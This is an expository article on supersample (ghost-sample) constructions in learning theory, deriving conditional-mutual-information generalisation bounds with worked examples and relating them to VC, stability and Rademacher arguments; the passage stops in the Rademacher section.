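# Supersample constructions and the generalisation guarantees proved with them

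## The generalisation gap and the information measures used to bound it

A learning algorithm takes a set of examples and returns a model, such as a classifier or a fitted curve. The model usually does better on the examples it learned from than on new ones. Generalisation theory studies mathematical limits on that difference, and supersample constructions are one way of proving them. They mix the training examples with unused ones and measure how much the trained model reveals about which ones it was trained on. They were introduced to fix a problem with earlier work, which measured the total information that a model carries about its training data. This quantity is infinite in some very simple cases with hardly any overfitting.

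The mean of ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 can be treated as a simple model, whose loss on any number is the squared distance between the two. Its expected loss is 0.9 on the ten numbers themselves and 1.1 on a fresh number from the same distribution. The second is higher because the mean has shifted towards the ten numbers used to compute it. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, give the general calculation. For n points in d dimensions, with variance σ² in each dimension, the two expected losses are σ²d(1 − 1/n) and σ²d(1 + 1/n), so they differ by 2σ²d/n.

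### Risk, gap and two meanings of "data-dependent"

The training set S = (Z₁, …, Zₙ) consists of n independent draws from an unknown distribution μ, and W is the model that the algorithm returns. The loss ℓ(w, z) measures how badly model w does on example z. Losses lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise (the squared distance above is an exception).

- The *empirical risk*, L_S(W) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(W, Zᵢ), is the model's average loss on its own training examples.
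- The *population risk*, L_μ(W), is the model's expected loss on a new example from μ.
- The *generalisation gap* is L_μ(W) − L_S(W).
- The *expected gap* averages this difference over training sets and over any randomness in the algorithm.

Many papers use "generalization error" for the gap or for its average. A small gap does not guarantee a good model. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same classifier has an expected gap of zero, even if that classifier is wrong half the time. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, write the expected population risk as the expected empirical risk plus the expected gap, and point out that an algorithm generally has to trade one against the other. The definitions also assume that new examples come from the same distribution μ as the training data.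 Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, give the example of blood oxygen, which is lower in people who live at high altitude. A diagnostic model trained on patients at sea level could fail on these people, and bounds on the gap do not cover that kind of failure.

People call a guarantee on the gap "data-dependent" in two senses. In the first, the bound's complexity term depends on the algorithm and on μ, so it can be small for an easy distribution and large for a hard one. The analyst cannot compute this term from a training set because μ is unknown. In the second sense, the analyst can compute the bound from the observed sample. The standard example is a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). It holds with high probability over the draw of S, and its complexity term is the distance between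 the algorithm's output distribution over models and a reference distribution that the analyst fixed before seeing the data. The two types are closely related, and Banerjee and Montúfar (2021) derive both from one inequality in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*.

Classical bounds are usually not data-dependent in either sense. They hold for every model in a class at once, and their complexity term describes the class. The best-known such term is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. Threshold classifiers on a line, which output 1 for every x at or above some cut-off t and 0 below it, have VC dimension 1. They can give a single point either label, but given two points, no threshold can label the left one 1 and the right one 0. For a class of VC dimension d, the gap is at most of order √(d/n) for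 every classifier in the class and every data distribution.

That generality has a price. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, observe that such a bound makes no reference to the algorithm, which may do much better than the worst member of its class. The distribution drops out too. Bu and colleagues cite neural networks fitted to labels that have nothing to do with the inputs: the training error is small and the error on new data is large. A bound that holds for every distribution has to cover this case, so it can't be small for the same networks on sensible data. (Rademacher complexity, a relative of the VC dimension, does respond to the data, but still not to which model the algorithm picks.)

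### Measuring information

The alternative is to measure how much the model depends on its training set. The basic tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = E_P[ln(P(X)/Q(X))].

Let P be a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 and Q a fair coin. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give *bits*, and one bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so the same divergence is 0.531 bits. The order matters, as D(Q‖P) is 0.511 nats. If Q gives probability zero to something that can happen under P, the divergence is infinite, which can make a generalisation bound that depends on it infinite too.

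*Mutual information* is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(X; Y) = D(P_{X,Y} ‖ P_X ⊗ P_Y).

The mutual information I(X; Y) is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is a copy of it that a noisy channel flips one time in ten. Seeing Y changes the odds on X from 50–50 to 90–10, and I(X; Y) is 0.368 nats. For discrete variables, I(X; Y) equals H(X) − H(X | Y), where the entropy H is the average uncertainty, so it cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

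*Conditional mutual information*, I(X; Y | K), is the mutual information between X and Y once K is known, averaged over the values of K. It can be larger or smaller than I(X; Y). Let X and K be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Y alone gives no information about X, so I(X; Y) = 0, but Y and K together determine X, so I(X; Y | K) = ln 2. If X, Y and K are instead three copies of one fair bit, then I(X; Y) = ln 2 and I(X; Y | K) = 0.

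The proofs rely mainly on two inequalities. The *data-processing inequality*, I(X; V) ≤ I(X; Y), holds when a variable V depends on X only through Y. For example, if the noisy bit Y is sent through a second channel with the same 10% error rate, the combined error rate is 18% and the information about X falls from 0.368 to 0.222 nats. By the same inequality, rounding a trained model or adding noise to it cannot increase the information it contains about the training set.

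The *Donsker–Varadhan inequality* turns an average under one distribution into an average under another, at the price of their divergence. For any function f for which the averages exist,

E_P[f] ≤ D(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^f].

For the same two coins, let f be 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.368 + 0.620 = 0.988. Changing the value on heads to ln 9 makes both sides 1.978, so the inequality can hold with equality. In learning theory, P describes the real situation, in which the model depends on the data. Q describes an imaginary one in which the model doesn't depend on the data, which makes averages under Q easy to work with.

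### The bound in terms of I(W; S)

*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) bounds the bias that arises when an analyst uses the data to choose which result to report. Suppose an analyst measures the activity of 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates best with weight change. The correlation tends to be weaker in a replication, because it was the strongest partly by chance. Let φ be the list of the m statistics the analyst might report and T the index of the one reported. If each statistic is σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected bias of the reported value is at most σ√(2 I(T; φ)), where I(T; φ) is the mutual information between T and φ. When T picks the largest of m independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation σ, I(T; φ) is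 ln m, and the resulting bound σ√(2 ln m) becomes exact as m grows.

Russo and Zou also simulated 1,000 statistics, only one of which had a true mean above zero. As that mean rose from 1 to 4, it became easier to predict which statistic would be selected, and both the information and the bias fell. Only the distribution had changed, since the selection rule and the number of candidates stayed the same. The VC dimension does not depend on the distribution, so it cannot reflect this kind of change.

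Training a model is also a selection made after seeing the data. Xu and Raginsky carried the result over to algorithms that choose from infinitely many models, and stated it with the information between the model and the whole training set, which is easier to evaluate. For losses in [0,1] it reads

|expected gap| ≤ √(I(W; S) / (2n)).

The proof is short. In the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, let P be the joint distribution of the model and its training set, and let Q pair the model with an independent sample of the same size. The divergence between them is I(W; S) by definition. Choose f to be λ times the gap, for a number λ > 0. Under Q the sample has no connection to the model, so for any fixed model the gap is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, each confined to an interval of length 1. A standard estimate, Hoeffding's lemma, then gives ln E_Q[e^f] ≤ λ²/(8n). Dividing the inequality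 by λ leaves

expected gap ≤ I(W; S)/λ + λ/(8n),

and λ = √(8n I(W; S)) makes the right side smallest. The same argument with the sign reversed gives the absolute value. For σ-sub-Gaussian losses the bound is √(2σ² I(W; S)/n), and losses in [0,1] have σ = 1/2. Steinke and Zakynthinou quote √(2 I(W; S)/n) for the bounded case, which is looser by a factor of two.

With 20 nats of information and 1,000 examples, the bound is 0.1. The output of an algorithm that chooses among a million models carries at most ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats of information about the training set, so with 10,000 examples the algorithm's expected gap is below 0.027. The bound is data-dependent in the first sense, since I(W; S) depends on both the algorithm and μ. I(W; S) is also the average form of the PAC-Bayes complexity term. Banerjee and Montúfar note that averaging the divergence from the reference distribution over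 training sets gives exactly I(W; S) when the reference is the best possible one.

### Infinite information with a tiny gap

In the earlier sample mean example, with a thousand numbers, the expected gap is 0.002 but the information is infinite. The training set determines the mean exactly, whereas the mean's distribution over all possible training sets is a smooth curve that gives any single number probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite. The squared loss adds a separate problem, because no single σ works for every model, so Bu and colleagues also work through an example that avoids it. The data are standard normal points in the plane, the model is the direction of their average, and the loss is minus the length of a point's projection onto that direction. This loss is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1 for every direction. The expected gap is √(π/(2n)), about 0.04 for a thousand points,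 and I(W; S) is still infinite.

Adding noise does not always make the information finite. In a second version, the algorithm returns the exact direction with probability 0.05 and otherwise a uniformly random one. The generalisation gap shrinks by a factor of twenty, but the information remains infinite because the output is still sometimes exact. Bu and colleagues get finite values by measuring the information about one training example at a time. For the mean of a thousand numbers, this gives a bound of about 0.045 on a gap of 0.002. The bound shrinks more slowly than the gap as the number of examples n grows, at a rate of 1/√n rather than 1/n.

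Computers store numbers to finite precision, so the information is never actually infinite. The cap is a harmless 44 nats for a single 64-bit number, but about 22 million nats for a network with a million 32-bit weights. With that cap, the bound drops below the trivial value of 1 only beyond 11 million examples. The actual information may be far lower, but the cap comes from the storage format, which has little to do with overfitting. Xu and Raginsky suggest deliberately rounding the model to a grid that gets finer as n grows, which gives a bound of order √(d ln(dn)/n) for d parameters. However, the rounded model is a different model and may no longer fit the training data.

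Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, study learners for threshold classifiers on the points 1 to N. The learners are *proper*, meaning they always output a threshold, and *consistent*, meaning they make no mistakes on the training set whenever some threshold makes none. For every such learner, randomised or not, there is a distribution under which its output reveals at least on the order of (log log N)/n² bits about its n training examples.

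The argument for deterministic learners goes through a table. Let N = 2ᵏ, and consider training sets made of n − 2 copies of the point 1 with label 0, a point i with label 0 and a larger point j with label 1. Write the learner's threshold for this training set in row i and column j. Consistency forces it to lie between i and j. After filling in the other half of the table by symmetry, Bassily and colleagues prove by induction that some row contains at least k + 1 different values. Doubling N puts two smaller tables on the diagonal. One has a row with many different low values and the other a column with many different high values, and the entry where that row and column cross is new to one of them. So each doubling adds a value. Now fix such a row, put nearly all the probability on the point 1, and spread the rest over the row's own point and the columns where the outputs differ. With probability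 of order 1/n² the training set has the required form, and then the output gives away which of about k/2 columns occurred. That takes log(k/2) bits, and k is log N. (If the different values lie in a column, the roles of i and j swap.)

Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2018), in *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning*, removed the factor 1/n². They noticed that shuffling the examples first never makes a learner reveal more information, so the proof can ignore their order. The bound is then of order log log N for every n ≥ 2. They also built classes of VC dimension d for which a learner must reveal d log log(N/d) bits.

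These results are easy to overstate. A double logarithm grows so slowly that it is only 6 for N = 2⁶⁴, so on a real computer the theorem alone rules out very little. The bad distribution depends on the learner, and Bassily and colleagues left open whether the result also holds for improper or inconsistent learners. They also show that if the learner knows the distribution of the inputs, O(d log n) bits are enough for any class of VC dimension d, whatever the size of the domain. Nachum and Yehudayoff (2018), in *Average-Case Information Complexity of Learning*, found a proper learner that reveals only O(d) bits for most of the classifiers it might have to learn. Even so, on an infinite domain no proper, consistent threshold learner has a finite limit on I(W; S) that holds for all distributions, although a VC dimension of 1 guarantees a small gap on any domain. Steinke and Zakynthinou add that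 this negative result extends to larger classes that contain thresholds, including linear classifiers in higher dimensions and neural networks.

They attribute the problem to the infinite information in a single data point from a continuous distribution. Consider an algorithm that returns its first training example, Z₁. I(W; S) is infinite because the output reveals every digit of Z₁. But the output is independent of the other n − 1 examples, so its expected loss on each of them equals the population risk. Only the Z₁ term of the empirical risk can differ in expectation, so the expected gap is at most 1/n. Overfitting depends on whether the output favours Z₁ over another point that could equally well have been in its place. Once the supersample is given, the output can reveal only which of the two points was in the training set, which is at most ln 2 nats per example.

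## Building a supersample and proving the basic bound

The ghost examples in a supersample don't have to exist. Steinke and Zakynthinou use them only in the analysis, and the algorithm itself trains on n ordinary examples. The construction has four steps:

1. Draw n pairs of candidates (Z_{i,0}, Z_{i,1}), all 2n of them independently from μ. Together they form the supersample Z.
2. Flip n fair coins, without looking at the candidates, to get the selection bits U₁, …, Uₙ.
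3. Train on the selected candidates, S = (Z_{1,U₁}, …, Z_{n,Uₙ}), to get the model W. The n candidates left over are the ghosts.
4. Compare the model's losses on the selected candidates with its losses on the ghosts.

With three pairs and the bits 0, 1, 1, the training set is Z_{1,0}, Z_{2,1}, Z_{3,1} and the ghosts are Z_{1,1}, Z_{2,0}, Z_{3,0}. An analyst could also start from a real training set, pair each of its n examples with a freshly drawn one, and shuffle each pair with a coin flip. Both methods give the same joint distribution, so results about the construction apply to ordinary training.

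### The gap as a signed difference of losses

The expected gap equals the average difference between ghost losses and training losses:

expected gap = E[(1/n) Σᵢ (ℓ(W, Z_{i,1−Uᵢ}) − ℓ(W, Z_{i,Uᵢ}))].

The bits are independent of the supersample, so whatever values they take, the selected candidates are n independent draws from μ. S therefore has the distribution of an ordinary training set, and the subtracted training losses average to the expected empirical risk. The ghosts are n further draws from μ, independent of S. Since the algorithm computes W from S and its own randomness alone, W is also independent of the ghosts, and its expected loss on each of them is the expected population risk. Subtracting the expected empirical risk from the expected population risk gives the expected gap.

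This fails if the bits depend on the candidates. If the data are standard normal and each bit picks the larger candidate in its pair for training, the training examples average 0.56 and the ghosts −0.56, so neither half looks like a sample from μ.

The same identity is more useful with the bits written as signs. Let Δᵢ = ℓ(W, Z_{i,1}) − ℓ(W, Z_{i,0}), a difference that ignores which candidate was the training example. Then

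expected gap = E[(1/n) Σᵢ (−1)^{Uᵢ} Δᵢ].

If the model were independent of the bits once the supersample is fixed, each sign would be a fair coin flip independent of Δᵢ, and every term would average to zero. So the expected gap can be non-zero only if the model carries some information about the bits. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) uses a variant with one loss per pair, (2/n) Σᵢ E[(2Uᵢ − 1) ℓ(W, Z_{i,0})], which gives the same value because the two candidates in a pair are interchangeable.

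### What conditional mutual information measures

The conditional mutual information (CMI) of an algorithm is

CMI = I(W; U | Z),

the information that the model carries about the selection bits when the supersample is known. Imagine an observer who holds the trained model and all n pairs, and has to say which member of each pair was the training example. As Banerjee and Montúfar also note, CMI limits how well anyone can do this. If the observer gets 90% of the bits right on average, the CMI must be at least 0.368n nats, by the same calculation as for the noisy bit in the previous section. Conversely, if the CMI is only 0.007n nats, no observer can average more than about 56%.

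The unconditional I(W; S) corresponds to a harder task, in which the observer has to reconstruct the training examples from the model without seeing any candidates. An observer who has the supersample faces only two options per pair, which puts a cap on CMI:

I(W; U | Z) = H(U | Z) − H(U | W, Z) ≤ H(U | Z) = H(U) = n ln 2.

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the equality after it uses the bits' independence from the supersample. Like I(W; S), CMI is at most the entropy of the model. Steinke and Zakynthinou also define a distribution-free version, which uses the worst possible supersample instead of averaging over supersamples. This version is never smaller than CMI and is also at most n ln 2.

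*Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) points out that if μ assigns probability zero to every individual value, I(W; U | Z) equals I(W; S | Z), because the training set and the supersample together determine the bits. For other distributions, the two candidates in a pair can be identical. Nothing can then reveal that pair's bit, but the pair has Δᵢ = 0 and so contributes nothing to the gap.

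The CMI can reach its cap even when an algorithm hardly overfits. The sample mean from the previous section is an example. With continuous data, the 2ⁿ possible selections all have different means with probability one, so an observer can work out every selection bit from the exact mean. The CMI of the sample mean is therefore n ln 2, the largest possible value.

The result is much better for thresholds. Suppose some threshold labels the data perfectly, and the learner returns the smallest training point with label 1. As with the mean, I(W; S) is infinite for continuous data. To find the CMI, fix the supersample and sort all its points with label 1 from left to right. The output is the leftmost of these points that the coin flips select for training. When the points belong to different pairs, each is selected independently with probability 1/2, so the output is the j-th point with probability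 2⁻ʲ. If two of them share a pair, one of the two must be selected, so the output can be no further right than the second of the two. Steinke and Zakynthinou calculate that the entropy of the output is below 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats for every supersample, regardless of its size, and the CMI can be no larger than this entropy.

CMI is never larger than I(W; S). The model depends on the supersample and the bits only through the training set, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

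I(W; S) = I(W; Z) + I(W; U | Z).

The first term on the right is the information about the supersample as a whole, and conditioning removes it. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, conclude that bounds based on CMI are tighter than those based on I(W; S). But the comparison also depends on the constants, as the proof below shows.

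### Post-processing and repeated analyses

The data-processing inequality applies to CMI as it does to I(W; S), so post-processing a model cannot raise its CMI as long as that step does not use the training data again.

CMI also adds up when an analyst runs several algorithms separately on the same data. For two outputs W₁ and W₂,

I(W₁, W₂; U | Z) ≤ I(W₁; U | Z) + I(W₂; U | Z).

The chain rule splits the left side into I(W₁; U | Z) and the information W₂ adds about the bits once W₁ is known. Because the algorithms use independent randomness, W₁ and W₂ are independent given the supersample and the bits. The added information therefore equals I(W₂; U | Z) minus the information the two outputs share given the supersample, so it cannot exceed I(W₂; U | Z). For example, if both algorithms return the first training example, the total is ln 2 and the sum on the right is 2 ln 2.

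The sum rule fails when the second algorithm can use the output of the first. Steinke and Zakynthinou sketch a counterexample. To make it concrete, let the data be 10,000 random real numbers between 0 and 1, written in binary.

- The first algorithm publishes the leading digit of each training example, after flipping each digit with probability 0.4. A pair reveals something only if its two candidates have different leading digits, which is true of half of them, and then it reveals 0.020 nats. The CMI is about 101 nats.
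- The second algorithm takes a list of digits as an extra input. If at least 55% of them match the leading digits of the training set, it publishes the whole training set, and otherwise it publishes nothing. For any fixed list, fresh data match at 50% of positions on average, and the probability of reaching 55% is below 10⁻²¹. The CMI is practically zero.

The second algorithm now receives the first algorithm's output. The noisy digits match at about 60% of positions, so the second algorithm almost certainly publishes everything, and the combined CMI is about 6,931 nats.

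The definition of CMI assumes that the bits are fair coin flips. They are no longer fair to someone who has seen the noisy digits, so the second algorithm's low CMI gives no guarantee. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore define *universal CMI*, the most information that the output can carry about the bits for any supersample and any distribution of the bits. Universal CMI does add up over adaptive analyses, but some algorithms with low CMI do not have low universal CMI.

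### Proof of the square-root bound

For losses in [0,1], Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

|expected gap| ≤ √(2 CMI / n).

The proof is structured like the one for I(W; S), but uses random signs instead of a random sample. Fix a supersample z and let f(w, u) = (1/n) Σᵢ (−1)^{uᵢ} Δᵢ be the average signed difference for model w and bits u. Let U′ be a second set of n fair coin flips, independent of everything else.

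In the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, let P be the joint distribution of W and U, and let Q be the joint distribution of W and U′. Under Q the model is paired with bits that played no part in its training. The divergence between P and Q is the information I(W; U | Z = z). Applying the inequality to t·f, for a number t > 0, gives

t E[f(W, U)] ≤ I(W; U | Z = z) + ln E[exp(t f(W, U′))].

For the last term, hold the model fixed at some w. The differences Δᵢ are now fixed numbers between −1 and 1, and the only random quantities are n independent signs. The exponential of the sum is a product of n independent factors. Each factor averages to

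½ exp(tΔᵢ/n) + ½ exp(−tΔᵢ/n) = cosh(tΔᵢ/n) ≤ exp(t²Δᵢ²/(2n²)) ≤ exp(t²/(2n²)).

The first inequality is cosh x ≤ exp(x²/2), which follows from comparing the two power series term by term. The second uses |Δᵢ| ≤ 1. The product of the n factors is therefore at most exp(t²/(2n)). This bound does not depend on w, so it still holds after averaging over W.

Dividing by t and averaging over supersamples turns the left side into the expected gap and the information into the CMI:

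expected gap ≤ CMI/t + t/(2n).

A larger t makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The best choice is t = √(2n · CMI), which makes both terms equal to √(CMI/(2n)) and their sum √(2 CMI/n). Applying the same argument to −f bounds the gap from the other side. The argument here uses the independence of the bits and the supersample a second time, since the signs average out only if the bits remain fair once the supersample is known.

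For losses in [0,1], the corresponding bound from the previous section was √(I(W; S)/(2n)). When the CMI equals I(W; S), the CMI bound is twice as large, because the difference of two losses ranges over an interval of length 2 and a single loss over an interval of length 1. The basic CMI bound is therefore smaller only when the CMI is less than a quarter of I(W; S). This always holds when I(W; S) is infinite, but it can fail for an algorithm that chooses among a few models.

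The definition of CMI does not involve a loss function, so the same CMI value bounds the gap for every loss in [0,1]. An engineer can train a classifier on a smooth loss and apply the bound to its error rate. Steinke and Zakynthinou also extend the method to statistics that are not averages over single examples, such as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

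### Squared gaps, low training error and unbounded losses

An expected gap of zero can hide large positive and negative gaps that cancel out. A second bound by Steinke and Zakynthinou rules this out:

E[gap²] ≤ (3 CMI + 2) / n.

The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to t·f² and uses an auxiliary normal variable to turn the square back into a sum of random signs. The paper later states the result with ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in place of the 2, but the proof gives 1.5 ln 3 ≈ 1.65. Some constant is necessary because an algorithm that ignores its data has a CMI of zero, but its average loss on n examples still fluctuates around the population risk, with a variance of order 1/n. The bound still concerns an average over training sets, like the bound on the expected gap. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, treat such averages separately from guarantees that hold with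 high probability for the one training set an analyst has.

When the model makes few mistakes on its training set, a different bound is much stronger. Consider a classifier with zero training error, where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If the classifier gets one member of a pair wrong, the observer knows at once that this member is the ghost. Every mistake on a ghost therefore reveals a full bit, so the CMI is at least ln 2 times the expected number of such mistakes, which is n times the expected population risk. Rearranged,

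expected population risk ≤ CMI / (n ln 2).

Steinke and Zakynthinou prove this for all losses in [0,1] and note that the constant is the best possible. For algorithms with some training error, they have

expected population risk ≤ 2 × expected empirical risk + 3 CMI / n.

The proof compares the ghost loss with twice the training loss and sets t = n/3. For a pair with losses a and b, averaging over a random bit gives ½ exp((a − 2b)/3) + ½ exp((b − 2a)/3). This expression is convex in a and b, so its maximum over losses in [0,1] is at one of the corners. It equals 1 when both losses are 0, about 0.95 when one is 1 and the other is 0, and about 0.72 when both are 1. Since it never exceeds 1, the logarithm in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is at most zero and only the CMI term remains.

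For losses outside [0,1], the square-root proof needs some other limit on the differences Δᵢ. Suppose that no model's losses on z and z′ differ by more than c(z, z′). The bound becomes √((2/n) · CMI · E[c(Z₁, Z₂)²]), where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent draws from μ. A cruder form that uses only the size of the losses is

|expected gap| ≤ √((8/n) · CMI · E[sup_w ℓ(w, Z₁)²]).

The cruder form of the bound can be about twice as large as the form with c. For squared error, standard normal data and models restricted to the interval from −1 to 1, the cruder form is 12.5 √(CMI/n) and the form with c is 6.5 √(CMI/n). Both are infinite if the model can be any real number, because the supremum is then taken over models arbitrarily far from the data.

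### Numbers for 10,000 examples

If an algorithm trained on 10,000 examples from a continuous distribution reveals the examples at k fixed positions and nothing about the rest, its CMI is k ln 2.

| Examples revealed | CMI (nats) | Square-root bound on the gap | Bound on population risk if training error is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 69.3 | 0.118 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
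| 5,000 | 3,466 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 1.18 | 1 |

With 100 examples revealed, only 100 of the 10,000 terms in the empirical risk can differ from the population risk in expectation, so the true expected gap is at most 0.01. The square-root bound is therefore twelve times too large. The zero-training-error bound, where it applies, gives exactly 0.01. For the threshold learner, the square-root bound is 0.017 and the zero-training-error bound is 0.0002. Futami and Fujisawa calculate that the true population risk for uniformly distributed inputs is about 0.0001.

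The bound with constants 2 and 3 lies in between. At a CMI of 69.3 nats and a training error of 5%, it limits the expected population risk to 0.121, compared with 0.168 from adding the square-root bound to the training error. At the same CMI, the square-root bound is tighter when the training error is above about 10%.

An algorithm that reveals everything gets a square-root bound of √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is vacuous. Steinke and Zakynthinou write that their bounds become non-vacuous as soon as the CMI falls below n ln 2, which is true of the bound for zero training error. The square-root bound drops below 1 only when the CMI is under n/2 nats. In this example that is 5,000 nats, equivalent to revealing about 7,200 of the 10,000 examples.

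### Mistakes that break the proof

A classifier that memorises its training labels and outputs 0 for every other input is a good test of whether the construction is set up correctly. If the inputs are continuous and the labels are coin flips, its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is 1/2. A correct calculation gives a CMI of n ln 2. Each of the following mistakes makes the information term zero, which falsely implies that memorising causes no gap between the two risks.

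The first concerns the reference distribution. The distribution of W given only the supersample averages over 2ⁿ possible training sets and is usually impossible to compute. The analyst can replace it in Q with a distribution that is easier to handle, as Banerjee and Montúfar's PAC-Bayes version of the bound does, though this makes the divergence larger. The replacement may depend on the supersample but not on the bits. If it could depend on the bits, the analyst could choose the algorithm's output distribution for the actual training set, and the divergence would vanish. The proof would then fail at the step that averages the signs, because the model would not be independent of them under Q. A subtler version of this mistake is to centre the reference distribution on weights pretrained on the selected examples.

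Ghosts must not influence training either. If the classifier memorises all 2n candidates, it does not depend on the bits, so its CMI is zero, and its losses on the ghosts and the selected examples are equal. But the ghosts are no longer new data, and the classifier is still wrong on half of new examples. Less obvious leaks can occur with real data, for example if someone scales the inputs with an average over the whole supersample or uses the ghost losses to decide when to stop training.

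The two candidates in a pair must also be exchangeable, which means that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose a hospital uses last year's records for training and this year's records as ghosts. The dates then determine the bits, so the bits have zero entropy given the supersample, and the CMI is zero for every algorithm.

A bound on the generalisation gap needs more than exchangeability. If each pair consists of two photographs of the same patient, the photographs are exchangeable, but a model trained on one will do unusually well on the other. The proof still bounds the difference between training and ghost losses, but the ghost loss underestimates the population risk. Futami and Fujisawa separate exchangeability from independence. Their bounds on the difference need only exchangeable pairs, but the two candidates must also be independent for the ghost loss to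 estimate the risk on new data.

They also show how the construction fails when data arrive one at a time and depend on what the learner did before. In the example, the learner's state is 0 or 1. In each round, both candidate labels are copies of the current state, each flipped with a small probability η, and the learner adopts the selected label as its new state. Suppose the candidates in some round are 0 and 1. Each label in the next round is then 1 with probability η if the bit selects the 0, and with probability 1 − η if it selects the 1. Later pairs therefore carry information about earlier bits, so the bits are no longer fair once the whole supersample is known.

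Futami and Fujisawa solve this by conditioning, in each round, only on the learner's history and the current pair. The current bit is then still fair, and the information terms from the separate rounds combine into a bound. With η = 0.1, the gap in this example is 0.18 and the bound is just under 1. The bound was tighter in their simulation with 21 threshold classifiers, where the distribution of new inputs depended on the current average threshold. After 200 rounds, the gap was 0.012 and the bound 0.047.

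## Earlier uses of ghost examples in uniform convergence, stability and PAC-Bayes proofs

Vapnik and Chervonenkis used an imaginary second sample in a proof published in 1971, almost fifty years before Steinke and Zakynthinou defined CMI. Stability and PAC-Bayes proofs later used imaginary examples too. All these proofs involve the signed sum from the previous section. For a fixed model w, it is

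f(w, U) = (1/n) Σᵢ (−1)^{Uᵢ} Δᵢ(w), where Δᵢ(w) = ℓ(w, Z_{i,1}) − ℓ(w, Z_{i,0}).

The proofs differ in how they limit f for a model that depends on the bits.

### The double-sample proof

The proof of a VC bound must limit the probability that at least one classifier in the class has a gap above ε. For a single classifier chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds this probability by exp(−2nε²). For a finite class, a union bound adds these probabilities, but for an infinite class the sum is infinite. Threshold classifiers that label the training points identically can still have different population risks, so the training set alone does not reduce the problem to a finite one.

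Audibert and Bousquet (2007), in *Combining PAC-Bayesian and Generic Chaining Bounds*, credit Vapnik and Chervonenkis with the solution, which is to compare the training error with the error on a second sample. Only the labels on 2n points then matter. The original proof shuffles all 2n points, but a shorter version swaps the members of each pair:

1. *Replace the population risk.* Suppose some classifier has a gap above ε. Pick one such classifier w using only the training set. The ghosts are independent of w, so its average ghost loss has mean L_μ(w) and variance at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, this average is above L_μ(w) − ε/2 with probability at least 1 − 1/(nε²), which is at least 1/2 when nε² ≥ 2. The ghost loss then exceeds the training loss by more than ε/2. The probability that some gap exceeds ε is therefore at most twice the probability that f(w, U) exceeds ε/2 for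 some w.
2. *Flip the signs.* Fix the supersample and one classifier. Only the coin flips are still random, and by Hoeffding's inequality f(w, U) exceeds ε/2 with probability at most exp(−nε²/8).
3. *Count the labelings.* Two classifiers that label all 2n candidates identically have the same value of f, so the union bound needs only one classifier for each labeling. If the class can label the candidates in at most N ways, then

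P(some gap > ε) ≤ 2N exp(−nε²/8).

This is useful only if N grows more slowly than exponentially with n, and there are 2²ⁿ conceivable labelings. The Sauer–Shelah lemma provides the limit. A class of VC dimension d can label m ≥ d points in at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d

ways, where C(m, j) is the number of subsets with j elements.

To prove the lemma, say that a collection of labelings *shatters* a subset of the points if it labels that subset in every possible way. The claim is that any N different labelings shatter at least N subsets, including the empty one. This is true for a single labeling, which shatters the empty subset. For a larger collection, choose a point x on which the labelings disagree, and split them into two groups by their label for x. By induction, each group shatters at least as many subsets as it has labelings, and none of these subsets contains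 x. If both groups shatter a subset T, the whole collection shatters both T and T with x added, which makes up for counting T twice. So the whole collection shatters at least N subsets. A class of VC dimension d shatters nothing larger than d points, so N is at most the number of subsets of at most d points.

Thresholds can label 2n distinct points in 2n + 1 ways, the most the lemma allows for d = 1. With 10,000 training examples, there are 20,001 labelings, and the double-sample proof shows that, with 99% probability, every threshold has a gap below about 0.11.

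According to Steinke and Zakynthinou, the name "ghost sample" comes from Luc Devroye, who also worked on the early stability bounds described below.

### Rademacher complexity

Counting is wasteful when many labelings are nearly the same. Two neighbouring thresholds may disagree on just one point, but the union bound adds their probabilities as if they had nothing to do with each other. Rademacher complexity keeps the random signs and drops the counting. Audibert and Bousquet define it as

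R = E[sup_w (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(w, Zᵢ)],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and "sup" takes the largest value over the class.

The link to the gap again goes through ghosts. The population risk of w is its expected ghost loss, and the largest of several averages is never more than the average of the largest values. Hence

E[sup_w (L_μ(w) − L_S(w))] ≤ E[sup_w f(w, U)] ≤ 2R.

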